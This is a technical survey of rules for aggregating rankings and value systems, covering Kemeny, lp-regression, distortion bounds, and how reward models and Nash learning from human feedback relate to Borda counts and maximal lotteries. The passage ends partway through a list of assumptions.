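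This reasoning applies when engineers judge which of several bridges is most likely to fail, but not when residents choose between a park and a pool, because there may be no correct ranking. Chloe puts the pool first because she wants to swim, not because she has misread evidence for the park.

The model can also fail even when there is a correct answer. If many voters rely on the same newspaper, their errors are not independent, and the result looks more certain than it is. The model also assumes that all voters are equally reliable, and that neighbouring options are equally easy to confuse wherever they are in the ranking. But two bridges in almost the same condition are easier to confuse than two in very different conditions.

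The distinction between error and disagreement matters most for large minorities. If more than half the voters submit the same ranking, Kemeny's rule returns it whatever the others prefer. Lederer, Peters and Wąs (2024), in *The Squared Kemeny Rule for Averaging Rankings*, accept this for elections and for estimating a true ranking, but not when every ranking should have some influence. In their example, a traveller wants hotels ranked 60 per cent by price, 30 per cent by reviews and 10 per cent by location, but Kemeny's rule ranks them by price alone.

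Lederer, Peters and Wąs revive another rule from Kemeny's 1959 article, which squares each swap distance before adding. To see the effect, take two rankings that disagree on d pairs and have weights α and 1 − α. If the collective ranking follows the second on k of those pairs, its distance is k from the first and d − k from the second. The two rules minimise

$$\alpha k+(1-\alpha)(d-k)\qquad\text{and}\qquad \alpha k^2+(1-\alpha)(d-k)^2.$$

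The first expression is linear in k, so it is lowest at one end, where the heavier ranking decides every pair. The second is lowest at k = (1 − α)d, which divides the pairs in proportion to the weights. In a test with six real hotels, price and user scores disagreed on 10 pairs. With 70 per cent of the weight on price, the squared rule followed price on seven pairs and user scores on the other three.

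Axioms don't settle which rule is better. Young and Arthur Levenglick characterised Kemeny's rule in 1978 with axioms that include respect for majorities. Lederer and colleagues show that replacing respect for majorities with proportionality between two rankings, and adding a mild continuity condition, leaves only the squared rule. A group therefore has to decide whether a majority should determine the whole ranking or only influence it in proportion to its size.

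Proportionality is harder to guarantee when there are many different rankings. *Proportional Representation in Rank Aggregation* (2025) constructs profiles in which one ranking has enough support to deserve some representation, but the squared rule returns a ranking that gives it none.

### From rankings to numbers

When agents report numbers, a group can measure distance by the gaps between them. Jacinto González-Pachón and Carlos Romero developed the family of rules with a consensus exponent p. Lera-Leri, Liscio and colleagues (2024), in *Aggregating value systems for decision support*, apply the family to values. Agent i has a weight w_i and reports a number T_i[j] for each item j, such as a value's position in a ranking, or how far an action promotes a value. The collective numbers T_S[j] are those that minimise

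$$U_p=\Big[\sum_i\sum_j w_i\,\big|T_i[j]-T_S[j]\big|^p\Big]^{1/p}.$$

Their main theorem shows that this is an ℓp-regression problem, a standard task in statistics. The proof stacks all the agents' numbers in one long column b. A matrix A repeats the unknown collective numbers x once for each agent, and both A and b include the factor w_i^(1/p). Minimising U_p then means minimising the length of Ax − b, with length measured by the same exponent p. This allows the group to use existing algorithms:

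- For p = 1, the solution is the weighted median of the agents' numbers for each item. Linear programming finds it, though sorting the numbers also works.
- For p = 2, the solution is the weighted mean, which has a direct formula.
- For p = ∞, only the largest gap counts. Linear programming finds a solution, and taking the midpoint between the lowest and highest number for each item always gives one.
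- For other values of p, an algorithm repeatedly solves a weighted version of the p = 2 problem. After each round it adjusts the weights according to how far each number is from the latest result.

Abia Alonso (2025), in a master's thesis on combining value systems, gives the example of three agents who report 5, 9 and 10. The median is 9, the mean is 8 and the midpoint is 7.5. With p = 3 the result is about 7.7. The higher p is, the more the agent who reports 5 pulls the result down.

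If the numbers were measurements of one true value, the choice of p would be a statistical question. The mean is the most likely true value when errors follow a normal distribution. The median is the most likely when they follow a Laplace distribution, in which large errors are more common, and the midpoint is a natural estimate when errors are equally likely anywhere within fixed limits. When people hold different values, their differences are not measurement errors, and the choice of p determines whose values count for more.

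These rules are easy to compute because they can treat each item separately, whereas Kemeny's rule can't. Suppose that for each pair of options, agents report 1 if they prefer the first and 0 if they prefer the second. U_1 then counts disagreements, and Kemeny's rule minimises it among results that form a ranking. The regression avoids Kemeny's computational problem by dropping that requirement, so its result may not rank the options. For p = 1 it takes the median for each pair, which is the majority preference, so Ana, Ben and Chloe's preferences again produce a cycle. The mean also produces a cycle, and the midpoint ties every pair.

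Lera-Leri and colleagues tested their method on two datasets where cycles can't arise. In one, they combined the positions of values in rankings, and in the other, they compared only two values.

### Energy policy in a Dutch municipality

In 2020 the Dutch municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân asked residents about its future energy policy. Each resident divided 100 points among six options and explained the choice in writing. Researchers used the answers to estimate each resident's value system, which had two parts. The first was a table of 0s and 1s showing which of five values the resident considered relevant to each option.

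The second part was a ranking of the values, which the researchers estimated by adding up the points the resident had given to the options linked to each value. If someone gave the options 30, 40, 10, 20, 0 and 0 points, and considered cost-effectiveness relevant to the first four, cost-effectiveness scored 100. The written explanations helped the researchers correct inconsistencies and break ties.

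Lera-Leri and colleagues combined the estimates for 795 residents, giving everyone equal weight. The table shows each value's collective position, where 1 is the highest possible.

| p | Cost-effectiveness | Nature and landscape | Leadership | Cooperation | Self-determination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 2.14 | 2.53 | 2.90 | 2.90 | 2.91 |
| 3 | 2.31 | 2.65 | 2.95 | 2.96 | 2.94 |
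| 10 | 2.74 | 2.89 | 2.99 | 3.00 | 2.99 |
| ∞ | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |

They treat values as tied unless their positions differ by more than 0.05. With p = 1, cost-effectiveness and nature share first place. With p = 2, cost-effectiveness comes first alone, and it stays there up to p = 10. With p = ∞, all five values tie. (The mean position is closely related to the Borda count. If no voter reports ties, both produce the same order.)

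The five-way tie carries very little information about the residents. In a group this large, each value is likely to have someone who ranks it first and someone who ranks it last, which puts the midpoint at 3. Everyone else could agree on a single ranking without changing the result. Moving from p = 1 to p = ∞ reduces the largest gap between a resident's position for a value and the collective position from three places to two, and increases the average gap by only 8 per cent. The change does little harm by these measures, but it leaves the group without a ranking.

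The links between values and options produce a similar problem at both ends of the family. The six options look identical, so the collective value system can't help the municipality choose between them. Since each resident's entry is 0 or 1, p = 1 amounts to a majority vote on every entry. No value had a majority for any option. The highest share was 45.2 per cent, for leadership as a reason to let the municipality take charge. All 30 collective entries are therefore 0, as though no value were relevant to any option. With p = ∞, all 30 are 0.5, because every entry had at least one resident with a 0 and at least one with a 1.

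The residents did prefer some options to others. On average they gave 29 points to letting the municipality take the lead and fewer than 5 to becoming a major energy supplier. Unlike p = 1 and p = ∞, the mean preserves some of this information, because each entry is then the share of residents who linked the value to the option. Adding up these shares for each option gives the same order as the average points, except that the fourth and fifth options swap places. Some of this match is automatic, since residents explained only the options they gave points to.

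### Religion in 34 countries

In the other case study, Lera-Leri and colleagues used the European Values Study, a large survey of attitudes, and treated each of 34 countries as one agent. They set a country's preference for "religiosity" over "permissiveness" equal to the share of respondents who considered religion important in their lives, with 0.5 meaning indifference. For each country, they also scored religious and non-religious people's views of divorce and same-sex parents on a scale from -1 to 1.

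| p | Preference for religiosity, countries weighted equally | Preference for religiosity, weighted by population | Judgement of same-sex parents by non-religious people, weighted by population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.504 | 0.444 | 0.187 |
| 2 | 0.535 | 0.495 | 0.059 |
| 3 | 0.548 | 0.521 | 0.015 |
| ∞ | 0.580 | 0.580 | -0.077 |

With population weights, the collective preference favours permissiveness at p = 2 and religiosity at p = 3. Non-religious people's collective judgement of same-sex parents is still positive at p = 3 but negative at p = ∞. The survey answers are the same in every row.

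Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Pluralistic Value Alignment*, an earlier study of the same data, list the figures for all 34 countries. Georgia has the highest preference for religiosity, at 0.94, and Czechia has the lowest, at 0.22. The result for p = ∞ is their midpoint:

$$\frac{0.94+0.22}{2}=0.58.$$

The other 32 countries could have any figures between these two without changing the collective preference. If Georgia left the group, Montenegro's 0.87 would become the highest figure and the collective preference would fall to 0.545.

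Population makes no difference at p = ∞ because the formula multiplies each gap by w_i^(1/p), which approaches 1 as p increases. For a country with 1 per cent of the population, this factor is 0.01 at p = 1, 0.1 at p = 2 and 0.63 at p = 10. The population-weighted mean is the share of people across these countries who consider religion important, about 49.5 per cent. The 0.58 is not the share in any country or in the population as a whole.

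Some results also depend on which of several equally good solutions the software returns. In the 2022 list, 17 countries have figures of 0.48 or less and 17 have figures of 0.51 or more. With equal weights, every number from 0.48 to 0.51 is therefore a median and minimises U_1. Lera-Leri and colleagues report 0.504 and conclude that the countries slightly prefer religiosity, but 0.49 is just as close to the countries' figures and would indicate a preference for permissiveness.

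A similar ambiguity explains why the two studies can report different results for p = ∞. For the judgement of divorce by non-religious people, the earlier study gives 0.234 and the later one 0.159. Both are optimal, because the largest gap in the data concerns a different question. Non-religious people's judgements of same-sex parents range from -0.85 in Azerbaijan to 0.70 in Iceland, so the largest gap can't be less than half that range, or 0.775. Any collective judgement of divorce from about -0.01 to 0.32 keeps the gaps on divorce below 0.775. Always taking the midpoint removes the ambiguity, but the formula doesn't require it.

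To help decision-makers choose p, Lera-Leri and colleagues suggest plotting how far each result is from the results for p = 1 and p = ∞. They call a value of p utilitarian if its result is closer to that of p = 1, and egalitarian if it is closer to that of p = ∞. The boundary was near 3 for the Dutch residents and between 2 and 3 for the countries. In the earlier study, with population weights, p = 2.5 was egalitarian for judgements of actions but slightly utilitarian for preferences between values. The same value of p can therefore be utilitarian for one set of data and egalitarian for another.

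### Are the rules utilitarian and egalitarian?

Lera-Leri and colleagues take these names from González-Pachón and Romero. Both names imply that the further a person's values are from the group's, the worse off that person is.

Even on this assumption, p = 1 maximises total welfare only if everyone's welfare falls by the same amount for each unit of distance. For agents who report 5, 9 and 10, the total distance is 5 from the median (p = 1) and 6 from the mean (p = 2), so the median is better. But if welfare falls with the square of the distance, the total loss is 17 with the median and only 14 with the mean, so a utilitarian would choose p = 2.

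Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues measure utility by squared distances, and they report that p = 1 left some of the Dutch residents with very low utility compared with other methods. Researchers also name the methods inconsistently. Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues suggest that their own method could count as egalitarian because it maximises the sum of utilities within each group, although utilitarians recommend maximising a sum. Abia Alonso calls the mean "egalitarian" and uses "fairness" for p = ∞.

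A more serious problem is that the same distance can matter much more to one person than to another. Abia Alonso and colleagues discuss replacing stairs with ramps, which greatly helps a small number of people. Suppose nine residents give accessibility a weight of 0.1 and a wheelchair user gives it 0.9. The supposedly utilitarian rule picks the median, 0.1, which is the lowest weight anyone proposed. But if the ramps would raise the wheelchair user's welfare by 20 units and lower everyone else's by 1, building them would raise total welfare by 11.

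The midpoint, 0.5, is better for the wheelchair user, and Abia Alonso and colleagues recommend p = ∞ for such decisions. But the rule helps this person because their values are unusual, whether or not they are badly off. If nine poor residents gave economic equality a weight of 0.9 and one rich resident gave it 0.1, the midpoint would again be 0.5, and the rule would move the group towards the rich resident. In the European data, p = ∞ makes non-religious people's collective judgement of same-sex parents more negative than the mean or the median does, and the couples affected are not among the agents.

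The rule can even misidentify who disagrees most. Suppose the collective numbers differ from Ana's by 0.5 on one item and from Ben's by 0.4 on each of five items. In the formula of Lera-Leri and colleagues, p = ∞ looks only at the largest single gap, so it gives priority to Ana, although Ben's gaps add up to 2. Abia Alonso and colleagues write the family differently:

$$\Big(\sum_i d(v,v_i)^p\Big)^{1/p}.$$

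The distance between the whole collective value system v and agent i's value system v_i is d. If d is the sum of the gaps, p = ∞ gives priority to Ben. Two groups could therefore both adopt p = ∞ as their ethical principle but favour different people because they define d differently.

Abia Alonso and colleagues recommend p = 1 when participants are representative of the population, p = ∞ when minorities need special care, and a value in between when turnout is uneven. Their main example is participatory budgeting, in which residents decide how to spend part of a public budget. In Paris, only about 6.5 per cent of residents voted in 2023, and research has found that low turnout benefits wealthier people.

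Raising p is a poor way to correct this bias. It gives low-income residents more influence only if their values are far from the collective result, and it does the same for anyone else with unusual values. *Finding our common moral values* (Abia, Serramia and Alonso, 2025), a longer version of the paper, recognises part of this problem and suggests p = 1 when a small group of residents wants only to undermine the process. Setting higher weights w_i for residents from groups that voted less can correct for turnout directly, at any finite p.

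### Comparing decisions instead of values

Abia Alonso and colleagues also object that a consensus on values need not lead to decisions that people accept. Two people may both rank security first while one thinks carrying guns promotes it and the other thinks carrying guns undermines it. A collective value system would still rank security first, but with an averaged meaning that neither person holds.

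The method of Lera-Leri and colleagues is vulnerable to this because it combines judgements and priorities separately. Suppose one person gives security a weight of 0.9 and judges that carrying a gun promotes it, with a score of 1. Two others give security a weight of 0.1 and judge that carrying a gun demotes it, with a score of -1. If no other value bears on the question, their overall scores for carrying a gun (weight times judgement) are 0.9, -0.1 and -0.1, and the mean is 0.23. But the mean weight is 0.37 and the mean judgement is -0.33, so the collective score is -0.12, which is negative even though the mean of the three people's own scores is positive.

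One remedy is to define values more narrowly. If "personal security" and "public security" are separate values, people can agree on what each means and disagree only about which matters more. Another remedy is to let people with similar interpretations form separate agreements.

Minimal decision divergence, the name that Abia Alonso and colleagues give to their proposal to compare decisions, instead changes what the distance measures. Abia Alonso turns this into a formula for agents who judge actions in the same way but weigh values differently. If value j gives action a a judgement of v_j(a), an agent with weights w_j gives the action a score of

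$$J(a)=\sum_j w_j\,v_j(a).$$

Value-oriented aggregation selects the collective weights closest to the agents' weights, while action-oriented aggregation selects the collective weights that give actions scores closest to the agents' scores.

The two methods can lead to opposite decisions. Suppose Ana cares only about clean air, Ben only about quiet and Chloe only about parking. Closing a street to cars gets a judgement of 1 for clean air, 1 for quiet and -1 for parking. With p = 1, every set of collective weights has a total distance of 4 from the agents' weights. Value-oriented aggregation could therefore give all the weight to parking and reject the closure, although two of the three agents support it. Action-oriented aggregation uses the agents' scores for the closure, which are 1, 1 and -1. The median is 1, so this method gives parking no weight and the group supports the closure.

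This advantage disappears at p = 2. Because scores are weighted sums, the mean of the agents' weights gives every action the mean of their scores, so the mean weights are optimal under both methods. The methods also agree for every p when there are only two values, because the gaps in scores for an action are then proportional to the gaps in weights. We therefore can't tell which method is better by testing them on only religiosity and permissiveness, with judgements that everyone shares.

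When p is greater than 1, action-oriented aggregation has a unique solution only if the list of actions is varied enough to distinguish the values, although the thesis argues that the solution is always unique. In the street example, moving weight from clean air to quiet never changes the score, so many sets of weights are equally good.

If decisions are what matter, the group could vote on them directly. Abia, Serramia and Alonso want to keep values because they make the reasons for a decision easier to understand. A value system can also guide decisions that nobody has voted on yet, but the method fits it only to the decisions on a list. When that list would be too long, Abia and colleagues suggest a sample, which gives whoever chooses it some control over the result. If the sample contains three versions of the street closure and one of every other project, agreement about the street counts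 three times. The method also counts a disagreement about a bench as much as one about a hospital unless someone weights the decisions by importance.

Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues' method limits how far an agreement can be from each member's value system, and they say it therefore implements minimal decision divergence. But the limits apply to values, not decisions. If two options score 0.50 and 0.49 under someone's values, a very small change in the weights can reverse the choice.

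## How much is lost when only comparisons between options are known?

A group that knows only how its members compare options can lose most of the welfare it could have had, or very little, depending on what it can assume about the utilities behind the comparisons. If the group judges outcomes by total utility, a rule is optimal when no other rule using the same comparisons has a smaller worst-case loss. Different assumptions about utilities lead to different optimal rules. The standard way of training language models on human judgements amounts to the Borda count, which is optimal under one assumption but has no guarantee under another.

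### Distortion

Suppose 100 agents choose between two options. Of these, 51 value the first at 0.51 and the second at 0.49, while the other 49 value the first at 0 and the second at 1. Majority rule picks the first option, whose total utility is 51 × 0.51, or 26.01. The second option would have given 51 × 0.49 + 49, or 73.99, about 2.8 times as much. The rankings show only that 51 agents prefer the first option, so no rule based on rankings alone can account for this difference in utility.

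In 2006 Ariel Procaccia and Jeffrey Rosenschein proposed measuring a rule by the largest such ratio, which they called its distortion:

$$\text{distortion}(f)=\max_{\text{rankings}}\ \max_{\text{utilities that fit them}}\ \frac{\max_a W(a)}{W(f)}.$$

Here W(a) is the total utility of option a, and W(f) is the total utility of the option that rule f picks, or the expected total if f picks at random. A rule with a distortion of 3 always achieves at least a third of the best possible total.

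*Representative Social Choice* defines utility as the share of people who agree with a decision, not as the strength of their preferences. It proves that majority voting on a large enough sample of yes-or-no issues nearly maximises the population's utility in this sense. By this measure, the first option in the example is better.

If each agent's utilities add up to 1, as they do here, majority rule between two options has a distortion of 3. The worst case is an even split in which the agents who prefer the winner are almost indifferent and the others care only about the loser. A lottery does better. For a split of 51 to 49, the best lottery picks the majority's option with a probability of about 50.7 per cent and guarantees two thirds of the highest possible total utility. However, a slim majority then has almost no effect on the result.

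*Computational Aspects of Distortion* (Ebadian, Latifian and colleagues, 2026) proves that the worst case always occurs when each agent values their top few options equally and the rest at 0. A lottery's ratio exceeds some number d when the best option's total utility minus d times the lottery's total utility is positive. This difference is a sum over agents, so each agent's utilities can be chosen separately to maximise it. Because the difference is linear in those utilities, it is largest at a corner of the set of utilities that fit the agent's ranking. The corners are exactly the cases where the agent's top few options have equal utility and the rest have 0.

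This makes it easy to find the worst case for the three agents whose rankings are ABC, BCA and CAB. If a rule picks A, the worst case is that agent 1 values all three options at 1/3, agent 2 values B and C at 1/2 each, and agent 3 values only C. A then has a total of 1/3 and C has 11/6, which is 5.5 times as much. By symmetry, picking B or C has the same worst case. A lottery with equal chances always has an expected total of 1, and no option can have more than 11/6, so the best option has at most 1.83 times the lottery's total. With these agents' earlier utilities, rescaled so that each agent's add up to 1, the best option has 1.31 times the lottery's total, so the actual loss can be much smaller than the guarantee allows.

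### When agents report full rankings

Rankings stay the same if one agent's utilities double, so they reveal very little about total utility unless something limits the utilities. The table gives the best possible distortion for m options under three assumptions. "Order m²" means distortion grows in proportion to m² when m is large.

| Assumption | Best rule that picks one option | Best rule that picks at random |
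|---|---|---|
| Utilities are non-negative | unbounded | order m |
| Each agent's utilities are non-negative and add up to 1 | order m² | order √m |
| Agents prefer options that are closer to them, and the aim is to minimise total distance | 3 | between 2.1126 and 2.1248 |

*Metric Distortion of Social Choice Rules* (2016) reports the limits in the first row. Choosing an option uniformly at random is enough to reach order m, because the best option is chosen with probability 1/m and the others can't have negative utility.

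The guarantees in the second row depend on a common scale for agents' utilities. *Best of Both Distortion Worlds* (2023) points out that assuming each agent's utilities add up to 1 is equivalent to allowing any non-negative utilities and dividing each agent's by their sum before measuring welfare. The guarantees therefore apply to welfare measured after this rescaling, and a group that adopts them makes the same kind of ethical choice as one that gives every agent's utilities an equal range.

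On this scale, plurality is within a constant factor of the best rule that picks one option. *Distortion in Social Choice Problems* (2021) describes the reasoning behind this result. At least n/m of the n agents rank the plurality winner first, and each of them values it at 1/m or more. Its total value is therefore at least n/m², while no option's total can exceed n.

No other deterministic rule can do much better. Suppose all agents rank the same option second, and equal numbers rank each of the other options first. If a rule picks the shared second choice, that option's total value is 0 when everyone values only their favourite. If the rule picks one of the favourites, its few supporters may value all m options equally, while everyone else values their own top two at 1/2 each. The shared second choice then has about m²/2 times the total value of the rule's pick.

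Under this assumption, the Borda count does not guarantee any share of the achievable utility. Suppose three agents rank four options as A > B > C > D, C > B > D > A and D > B > A > C. B wins with 6 points against 4 for each of the others, but if each agent values only their favourite, B has a total utility of 0. Plurality, which most voting theorists dislike, therefore looks far better than the Borda count, which Maskin derived from axioms. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) treats such recommendations as a reason to doubt this version of the framework.

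Boutilier, Caragiannis and colleagues proved in *Optimal social choice functions* (2015) that the distortion of randomised rules must grow at least in proportion to the square root of the number of options. To see why, suppose there are 100 options and 1,000 agents, split into ten groups of 100 that each have a different favourite. Any lottery gives at least one of these favourites a probability of 10 per cent or less. Suppose that option's supporters value it at 1 and everything else at 0, while the other 900 agents value every option at 0.01. The option then has a total value of 109, and every other option has 9. The lottery's expected total is at most 0.1 × 109 + 0.9 × 9 = 19, so its distortion is at least 109 / 19, or about 5.7.

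Boutilier and colleagues also designed a random rule that nearly reaches this limit. Its distortion is at most a constant times √m × log* m, where log* m is no more than 5 for any realistic number of options m. *Optimized Distortion and Proportional Fairness in Voting* (2022) presents a rule that removes the log* m factor.

These results concern the hardest possible profile, but a group can also find the best lottery for its actual rankings. Boutilier and colleagues showed that linear programming can do this efficiently, and Ebadian and colleagues simplified the program by using the all-or-nothing worst cases. They also calculated exact distortions for random scoring rules with up to five options. These distortions were much lower than the formulas for large m suggest, and they changed which of these rules looked best.

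Planning for the worst case makes sense only if the group knows nothing about how utilities are distributed. In another model, Boutilier and colleagues assume a known distribution and maximise expected welfare. If the distribution is symmetric across agents and options, an option's expected utility to an agent depends only on its position in that agent's ranking. The best rule therefore scores each position by its expected utility and adds up the scores. If utilities are independent and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the expected utilities of an agent's first, second and third choices among three options are 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. The gaps are equal, so the best rule is the Borda count. If most people care only about their favourite, the best scores are closer to those of plurality.

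### If preferences reflect distances

The bottom row of the table applies when agents and options have positions in some space, such as a political spectrum, and the distance between an agent and an option measures how bad the option is for that agent. The positions can be unknown, as long as the distances obey the triangle inequality, meaning that a detour is never shorter than the direct route.

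Suppose one agent prefers a to b, another prefers b to a, and the options are 2 units apart. The first agent may be halfway between the options while the second is at b. The total distance from the agents is then 3 for a and 1 for b, so picking a triples the total distance. If instead the first agent is at a and the second is halfway, picking b is equally bad. A coin toss gives an expected total distance of 2 in both cases, which is twice the minimum.

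Gkatzelis, Halpern and Shah proved in 2020 that some deterministic rule has a ratio of at most 3. One such rule, Plurality Veto, starts by giving each option a point for every agent who ranks it first. The agents then take turns removing a point from the option they like least among those with points left, and the option that loses the last point wins.

Progress on random rules was slow until recently. *Improving Randomized Metric Distortion to 2.1441* (Shah, 2026) reports that the best distortion guarantee fell from 3 to 2.753 and then to 2.5 before reaching 2.1441. *Stable Voting Rules on the Edge of Optimal Metric Distortion* (Cai, Frank and colleagues, 2026) lowered it to 2.1248. No rule can guarantee less than 2.1126, so very little improvement is still possible.

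The type of comparison also matters. A rule that uses only the share of agents who prefer one option to the other in each pair can't guarantee less than 3. Cai and colleagues show that a rule can guarantee 7/3 if it also uses how often each option is the favourite among three.

Assuming distances puts everyone's dissatisfaction on one scale, so it assumes a way to compare people. It also limits how much they can disagree. If Ana is close to both the park and the library and Ben is close to the park, Ben can't be far from the library. In reality, two people who both like the park may well disagree about the library. A group that is unsure whether to assume distances could use the rules from *Best of Both Distortion Worlds*, which are close to optimal both for distances and when each person's utilities add up to 1.

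### How reward models turn into Borda counts

Developers of language models rarely collect full rankings. They use people's choices between two responses to fit a reward model, which gives every response a numerical score. The usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that someone prefers response y to response z is

$$\sigma\big(r(y)-r(z)\big),\qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

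Two options with equal rewards each have a 50 per cent chance of being preferred, and an option whose reward is higher by 1 has a 73 per cent chance. Developers look for the rewards that make the collected answers most likely.

This method treats disagreement as noise around one true score. When people really want different things, it becomes an aggregation rule, and Halpern gives a short proof that the rule is the Borda count. Let P(y, z) be the share of people who prefer y to z, counting a response against itself as 1/2, and let D(z) be the probability that z is drawn for a comparison. With unlimited data, fitting the model means minimising

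$$-\sum_{y,z} D(y)\,D(z)\,P(y,z)\,\log\sigma\big(r(y)-r(z)\big).$$

1. At the minimum, the derivative with respect to each reward r(y) is 0. Working it out gives

$$\sum_z D(z)\,P(y,z)=\sum_z D(z)\,\sigma\big(r(y)-r(z)\big).$$

2. The left side is the probability that y beats a randomly drawn response, which is its Borda score on a scale from 0 to 1.
3. The right side is the same increasing function of r(y) for every response. A response with a higher Borda score must therefore have a higher reward, and vice versa.

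The proof assumes that the data give the true shares for every pair, that each response can have any reward, and that a minimum with finite rewards exists.

The nine residents from the discussion of Kemeny's rule show what the fit loses. Six of them prefer the park to the library, seven prefer the library to the pool, and five prefer the pool to the park. The park and the library get the same reward, 0.45 above the pool's, because their Borda scores are equal. The fitted model therefore implies that residents are evenly split between the park and the library, although two thirds prefer the park. It also implies that 61 per cent prefer the park to the pool and 61 per cent prefer the library to the pool, although the true shares are 44 and 78 per cent.

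After fitting the rewards, developers train the language model to produce responses that score well, usually with a penalty for departing from its original behaviour. As they weaken the penalty, the model produces the Borda winner more often. Halpern adds that some developers first replace the answers for each pair with the majority's answer. This changes the rule to Copeland's, which ranks responses by how many majority contests they win. The residents' three options would then tie, with one win each.

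Developers can limit the effect of near-copies on Borda scores by giving less weight to responses with many close neighbours, as Halpern describes. They then have to decide how to measure closeness.

### When a reward model overrules everyone

A real reward model must also score responses that nobody has compared, so it can't assign every reward freely. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) studies models that compute each response's reward as a weighted sum of its fixed numerical features. It proves that fitting such a model can violate unanimity, which means that the model can give the lower of two rewards to the response everyone prefers.

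The following example adapts their proof. There are three quite different responses, X, Y and Z, each with a near-copy.

| Response | First feature | Second feature |
|---|---|---|
| X | 2 | 1 |
| X′ | 1.99 | 1 |
| Y | 1 | 1 |
| Y′ | 0.99 | 1 |
| Z | 0 | 0 |
| Z′ | -0.01 | 0.005 |

Of the people comparing them, 60 per cent give the features weights of 1 and 4, so they rank the responses X, X′, Y, Y′, Z′, Z. The other 40 per cent give them weights of -1 and 0, so they rank them Z′, Z, Y′, Y, X′, X. Everyone prefers Z′ to Z. (The paper's own weights for the majority, 1 and 1, would put Z first, but this slip does not affect the theorem.)

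Of the 15 pairs, 12 compare clearly different responses, and these largely determine the fit. Y is halfway between X and Z in Borda score, so the best fit spaces the three rewards almost evenly. The first feature alone can produce this spacing, and the fitted weights are about 0.27 for the first feature and 0.01 for the second. Z′ has slightly less of the first feature than Z and slightly more of the second. The majority cares a great deal about the second feature, but its fitted weight is so small that the reward for Z′ is still about 0.003 lower than for Z.

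Each individual ranks options by a weighted sum of the same two features, so the model could represent a ranking that respects unanimity. But one pair of weights must fit every comparison at once, and the best overall fit can misorder two options that everyone ranks the same way. Ge and colleagues prove this result for a wide class of methods that penalise wrong predictions, including Bradley–Terry. Halpern reports that *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) extends the result to richer reward models.

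Any rule in this setting that uses only the majority's preference for each pair can also violate unanimity. Ge and colleagues propose a rule that considers only the rankings a weighted sum can produce and discards those that contradict a unanimous preference. It then fills the places from the top down, each time choosing the response with the most majority wins among those that the remaining rankings allow in that place. The rule is fast to compute, but it ranks a given set of responses and has no guarantee for new ones.

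The theorem shows that a response everyone prefers may not get the higher score, which cannot happen when rewards are unrestricted. This matters, even though perfect unanimity is rare and the gap in the example is tiny, because the Borda equivalence seemed to rule it out.

### Maximal lotteries and Nash learning

Another approach avoids scores altogether and picks responses with a maximal lottery. For each pair of options, let the margin M(y, z) be the share of people who prefer y to z minus the share who prefer z to y. A lottery p is maximal if its expected margin against every lottery q is at least 0:

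$$\sum_{y,z} p(y)\,q(z)\,M(y,z)\ \geq\ 0.$$

The lottery is an equilibrium strategy in a two-player game. Each player names an option, and the player whose option more people prefer wins an amount equal to the majority's margin. Such an equilibrium always exists. If one option beats all others in majority comparisons, it gets probability 1.

For the nine residents, the margins are 3/9 for park over library, 5/9 for library over pool, and 1/9 for pool over park. In a cycle of three, each option's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two, so the park gets 5/9, the pool 3/9 and the library 1/9. Against the library, for instance, the lottery gains 3/9 when it picks the park and loses 5/9 when it picks the pool, and these cancel when weighted by their probabilities. The Borda count ties the park and the library, but the lottery picks the park five times as often as the library.

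Nash learning from human feedback applies this idea to language models. Developers train a model to predict which of two responses people prefer, then train the language model to produce responses that beat those of any rival. In practice, the rivals are earlier or current versions of the language model itself. As in ordinary reward training, a penalty usually keeps the language model near its original behaviour.

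Adding exact copies of a response doesn't change the total probability that a maximal lottery gives to the original and its copies. Adding near-copies can change it, however similar they are, because even a slight preference between two versions counts as a margin.

### What mistakes reveal about strength of preference

People do not compare responses perfectly, and their inconsistency is useful. Someone who barely prefers one response will often choose the other, while someone with a strong preference rarely will. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang use this to get guarantees that do not worsen as the number of options grows. They assume that a person with utilities u(y) and u(z) prefers y with probability

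$$\sigma\big(\eta\,(u(y)-u(z))\big).$$

The parameter η (eta) measures how reliably answers follow utilities. When η is 0, either answer is equally likely, and when η is very large, answers depend almost entirely on which option has the higher utility. The table shows the chance of choosing the better option for two gaps in utility, then the worst-case distortion of maximal lotteries and an upper limit on the worst-case distortion of the Borda count.

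| η | Gap of 0.1 | Gap of 1 | Maximal lotteries | Borda, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 62% | 99% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 73% | over 99.9% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The exact figure for maximal lotteries is

$$\frac{\eta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\eta}}{1-e^{-\eta}},$$

which is close to η/2 when η is large. The upper limit for Borda is the square of this figure. Its true worst case is at least about η for large η, so Borda loses at least twice as much as maximal lotteries and perhaps far more.

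Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, give a short version of the argument for maximal lotteries. A person whose utility for y exceeds that for z by d contributes an expected margin of 2σ(ηd) − 1. For d between 0 and 1, this curve starts at 0 with a slope of η/2 and flattens as it rises, reaching a height c at d = 1. It therefore lies below the line (η/2)d and above the line cd. With the mirror image for negative d, this gives

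$$\text{margin of } y \text{ over } z\ \leq\ \frac{\eta}{2}\,u(y)-c\,u(z).$$

Let y be drawn from the maximal lottery and let z be the option with the highest average utility. By definition, the lottery's average margin against z is at least 0. Averaging the inequality over people and draws therefore gives that (η/2) times the lottery's average utility is at least c times the best option's. So the best option's average utility is at most (η/2)/c times the lottery's, which is the formula above.

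No rule can improve on this factor if there are many options and each person makes only one comparison. For example, suppose η = 10 and 4.8 per cent of people value one special option at 1 and everything else at 0. The other 95.2 per cent value the special option at 0 and everything else at 0.01. The small group nearly always chooses the special option, and the large group chooses against it only slightly more often than not, so every comparison splits 50–50. The data therefore don't distinguish the special option from the others, even though its average utility is 0.048, about five times their average of 0.0095.

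The guarantee for maximal lotteries rests on several assumptions:

- Everyone's utilities lie between 0 and 1.
- Answers follow the formula above, with the same η for everyone.
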